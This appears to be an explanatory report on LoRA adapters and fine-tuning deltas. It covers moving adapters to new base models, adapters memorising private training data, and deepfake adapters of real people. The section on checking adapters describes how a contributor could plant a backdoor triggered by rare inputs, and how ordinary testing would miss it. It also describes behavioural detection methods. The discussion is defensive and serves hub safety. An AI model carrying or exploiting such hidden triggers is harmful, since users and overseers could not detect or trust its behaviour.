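A new base model can make a whole collection of adapters unusable, as happened with Apple's. Apple let app developers train LoRAs for the language model built into its phones and computers. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, an adapter takes up about 160 MB, and each version of the training toolkit matches a specific version of the base model. Developers therefore had to train a separate adapter for each toolkit version. The last toolkit doesn't work with version 27 or later of Apple's operating systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, an undated thread on Apple's developer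 forum, someone replying for the company wrote that Apple no longer supports adapters as of that version.

A smaller file would not have helped these developers, because Apple controls which base model a device runs. Public models are safer in this respect, because anyone who keeps a copy of Llama 3.1 8B can go on using its adapters, though without the improvements in newer models.

Retraining a large collection of adapters costs far more than sending it. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company with 2,000 adapters that each take four hours to train on one accelerator, so retraining them all for each new base model would take 8,000 accelerator-hours. At 168 MB per adapter, sending the collection at 100 megabits per second would take 7.5 hours, and storing it would cost about $4 a month at Hugging Face's public rate.

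An old adapter may load on a new base and still work badly. The change sBAx that a LoRA makes to a layer's output depends on x, the numbers the layer receives from the rest of the model. In the earlier rank-1 example, A = (3, 0, 1, 2), B = (1, 0, 2, −1) and s = 0.5. If x = (1, 0, 0, 0), then Ax = 3 and the adapter adds (1.5, 0, 3, −1.5). If further training of the base moves the same signal to the second position, so that x = (0, 1, 0, 0), then Ax = 0 and the adapter adds nothing, although A and B have not changed.

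### Moving an adapter to a new base

In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with adapters that had learned how 19 people tag films. Each adapter chose one of 15 tags from a film's description. The researchers tested one update that kept the base model's structure and three that changed it. The table shows average accuracy. The general adapter learned the same task from other people's tags.

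| | Qwen3-4B, same structure | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old base, personal adapter | 58.9% | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New base, general adapter | 44.5% | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| New base, copied personal adapter | 51.6% | – | – | – |
| New base, Heirloom | 58.1% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| New base, retrained on the person's tags | 58.3% | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

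Copying the personal adapter to a new base model kept only about half of its advantage over the general adapter, even though the two base models had the same structure. In the other three cases, the old adapter didn't fit the new model. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, has 24 layers instead of 28 and uses a different kind of attention in three-quarters of them.

Heirloom trains a new adapter to imitate the old one:

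1. The old base and personal adapter process stored film descriptions and record a probability for each of the 15 tags.
2. The phone removes the old base from memory and loads the new one.
3. A new adapter, which starts as a copy of the general one, learns to produce the same probabilities.

This recovered nearly all of the accuracy without the person's original tags. When the phone had no stored descriptions and the new base wrote its own, accuracy was 1.3 to 3.2 points below the old level. Moving to the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery.

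Heirloom's method needs a working copy of the old base model. The evidence for it is strongest on tasks that involve choosing among a few labels. Individual answers can also change even when overall accuracy stays the same. After Heirloom's updates, the models got 13% to 15% of the previously correct answers wrong, so an owner who depends on particular answers has to test them again.

ReLoRA searches for the best mixture of the old adapter and the change in the base model, then starts retraining from that mixture. Xu and colleagues report that this reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the methods they compared it with. At the maximum speedup, the 8,000 accelerator-hours would fall to about 900.

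Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, correct the mismatch in x more directly. They run the same text through both base models and calculate a matrix that translates the new model's internal numbers into the old model's. Multiplying A by this matrix gives the old adapter inputs closer to those it learned from. They moved adapters from Qwen2.5 to its image-reading version this way, then trained them further on the new task. On most tasks, these adapters did better than newly initialised ones.

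Converting an adapter without any training would take less computation. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a method for doing this between language models, and *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes one for image generators. Such conversions can fail badly. When Chen and colleagues tried an earlier method, LoRASuite, on the Phi update, the converted adapter scored 8.9%, while the new base scored 26.3% without an adapter. They had to write their own implementation of LoRASuite, which could explain part of the failure.

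### Moving a full-model delta

Full-model deltas can still work after a small change of base model, without any further training. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 8B base from those of Meta's instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 8B base.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | MMLU |
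|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 76.6 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.4 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base with the 3.0 delta | 79.8 | 29.9 | 83.3 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 | 72.9 |

The old delta provided 78% of the gain that Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 gave on GSM8K, but only 34% on MATH. Across all six tests in the study, the model with the transferred delta averaged 62.3, close to Llama 3.0 Instruct's 60.9 and below Llama 3.1 Instruct's 67.6. The owner of an old delta can therefore keep its benefits, but doesn't get those of newer fine-tuning.

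How well a delta transfers depends heavily on the distance between the two bases. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned several checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B on mathematics and moved the deltas between them. The final checkpoint scored 65.5 on GSM8K by itself. Adding a delta from a checkpoint halfway through the last training stage raised this to 77.1, slightly above the 75.5 from direct fine-tuning. Adding a delta from a much earlier checkpoint instead lowered the score to 19.6. Further fine-tuning then brought it up to 78.6, but this required the training data and more computing.

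Sometimes old fine-tuning is no longer worth transferring to a new model. Llama 3.1 Instruct already scored 33.0 on a knowledge test in Sinhala, and adding the old Sinhala delta lowered this to 32.3. By contrast, a Turkish delta raised the model's score on the Turkish test from 27.7 to 43.2.

### Checking what an adapter does

A small file can have a large effect on a model. TinyLoRA's 26 bytes made Qwen better at mathematics, and Park and Lee's 16-bit Alpaca adapter unintentionally made it worse at following instructions. A malicious contributor could also train a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input.

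The checks that take the least work examine only the file. When Liu and colleagues collected their 958 public adapters, they accepted only files in safetensors, a format that stores numbers and cannot run hidden code when a program loads it. They also removed files whose matrices had the wrong shape or contained invalid or abnormally large values. These checks catch broken files and prevent hidden code from running on loading, but an adapter with harmful behaviour can pass all of them.

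A hub could also check whether an adapter matches its description. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) studied adapters made from "skills", which are documents that tell a model how to do a type of task. They used words from the model's vocabulary to describe the directions in which an adapter changes the model, then compared these words with the document. An adapter's own document scored higher than a similar one about 90% of the time. This comparison can reveal a wrong description, but it can't detect one harmful instruction in an otherwise accurate document. All of these adapters came from the same generator, so public adapters would probably be harder to match to their descriptions.

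Ordinary testing finds common problems but often misses rare ones. Suppose an adapter misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000. A test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of including such a prompt, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. By the estimate used earlier for recycling adapters, running that many prompts takes about three times as much computation as training a LoRA on a small dataset. If an attacker made the adapter misbehave on an input that users would hardly ever type, even a test with 30,000 prompts would probably miss it.

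Swadha and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the document behind an adapter from the adapter's weights. The model recovered 90% to 93% of the instructions in prose from rank-64 adapters trained to recite their documents, but only 1% to 2% from adapters trained on answers that followed the document, which is closer to how people usually train adapters.

Comparing the model's behaviour with and without the adapter worked better. The researchers trained two adapters to play a text game with an arbitrary extra step, such as checking the player's inventory just before the winning move. An AI agent that could run both the base and the adapted model identified the correct rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never reported the wrong one. However, the adapters followed their rules in 87% and 85% of games, which gave the agent far more chances to notice than a backdoor would.

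A hub with limited resources could run file checks on every upload and reserve long behavioural tests for popular adapters. In Kliukovkin's census, testing the most popular 10% of adapters would have covered 51% of downloads. Maintainers who merge contributions also need the broader tests that Raffel proposed. Apple tells developers to evaluate each adapter for every model version, so they have to retest as well as retrain when the base model changes.

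### Secrets in the training data

Sharing an adapter may also expose private information from its training data. Tan and colleagues tested this by planting secrets in invented personnel records. They trained a rank-4 LoRA on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer questions about the records. The prompt contained the answers to ordinary questions, but the answers to questions about the secrets appeared only as training targets, so the adapter had to memorize them.

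Some secrets were two-digit codes containing 6.6 bits of information each, and others were eight-digit identifiers containing 26.4 bits each. The researchers trained one adapter with SFT and another with GRPO, and both answered every ordinary question correctly. The SFT adapter stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of those in the eight-digit identifiers, while the GRPO adapter stored none of either.

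GRPO had little to reinforce because the model almost never guessed a secret, whereas SFT showed it the correct answer every time. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, at most ten of the model's 1,536 answers were correct, and it never guessed an eight-digit identifier.

Repetition made a large difference with SFT. The number of guesses in this table is a rough estimate based on the average number of bits the adapter had not stored.

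| Times an eight-digit identifier appeared in the training set | Bits stored | Equally likely guesses left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 million |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 6 |

After four appearances, for example, the adapter was missing 7.5 of the 26.4 bits, which leaves about 180 possibilities.

An adapter can't reveal more information than its file contains, but this limit does little to protect privacy. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-weight model could hold 10 MB of information, enough for about three million eight-digit identifiers. Even TinyLoRA's 208 bits could in principle hold seven. Privacy depends on what the adapter stores, since a single password or medical record may be enough to cause harm.

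Stored information isn't always easy to extract, and Tan and colleagues measured only storage. The recited skill documents show that extraction can work very well when the text itself was a training target. Training with RL reduces the risk for facts the model would not produce on its own, but does not eliminate it, as the addition experiment showed.

The safest remedy is to remove private details before training. If that isn't possible, removing repeated copies from the training data should reduce how much the adapter memorizes. A contributor could also plant a few invented secrets in the data and, before uploading the adapter, check whether it has learned them. Heirloom avoids the problem by keeping personal adapters on the phone, but then nobody else can use them.

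### Adapters that imitate real people

Small files also make harmful adapters easier to distribute. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied image generators fine-tuned to depict real people. On Civitai, a hub for such models, they found 34,439 tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. Users had downloaded these models 14,908,183 times, and 80% of the models were tagged as LoRAs.

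These figures count models and downloads, not images or victims. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and some of the models may not have been intended for sexual content. But 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy", and many descriptions suggested sexual use more openly. Some of the people depicted were not celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

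The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They report 2,083 deepfake models, although their counts for the two families add up to 2,081. By either count, about 96% depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of them and Hugging Face hosted 197.

Small files make these models easier to distribute, but Hawkins and colleagues consider efficient fine-tuning the main reason for their growth. Someone can train one in about 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

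Hugging Face banned content that depicts people without their explicit consent, but judging by the 197 models, it seems to have acted mostly on complaints. Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages but did not clearly ban models that could produce them, so an uploader could stay within its rules by choosing harmless sample images.

Civitai later changed its position and committed to removing all deepfakes of identifiable people. The Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the commitment in an amendment dated 27 May 2025 to the study's press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. The institute expected all of the roughly 35,000 models to disappear once Civitai had carried out the policy. The commitment doesn't prove that Civitai removed the models, and deleting them from the hub wouldn't delete copies that people had already downloaded.

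Hubs can act before a model spreads. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs require evidence of consent for models of real people and ban repeat offenders. Bans could have a noticeable effect, since one user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models. But screening by names and tags misses uploaders who hide what a model is for.

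### Missing licences and training records

Many honest contributors also leave out information that others need, such as a licence. A public download link doesn't by itself give permission to change or redistribute a file, so adapters without a licence are risky to reuse. Liu and colleagues left such adapters out of their collection. A user may also have to follow the base model's licence, which the adapter's author can't waive.

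Records of the base model are often missing too, even for popular repositories. Lan and colleagues found no usable base-model information for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth of repositories on Hugging Face. Existing records can be wrong because uploaders often copy them from other repositories. These findings cover all kinds of models, and records for adapters may be better because adapter configuration files usually name the base model.

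A wrong record of the base model is especially risky for an adapter. Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have matrices of the same shapes, so an adapter trained on one can load on the other without an error, and the user may notice only that the answers are worse.

Missing training data makes the other problems harder to solve, because without it a user can't easily retrain an adapter for a new base model, check the adapter for private information or find out whether its author had permission to use the data. Dinh and colleagues ruled out one transfer method partly because it would have required retraining public adapters on unreleased data.

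For each new adapter, GRAFT's library stores a description of the task, the base model it works with and the earlier adapter from which training started. This record adds almost nothing to the file size. A hub could improve its records by requiring the same information with every upload, along with a licence and a description of the training data, but it would still have to trust contributors to provide it truthfully.
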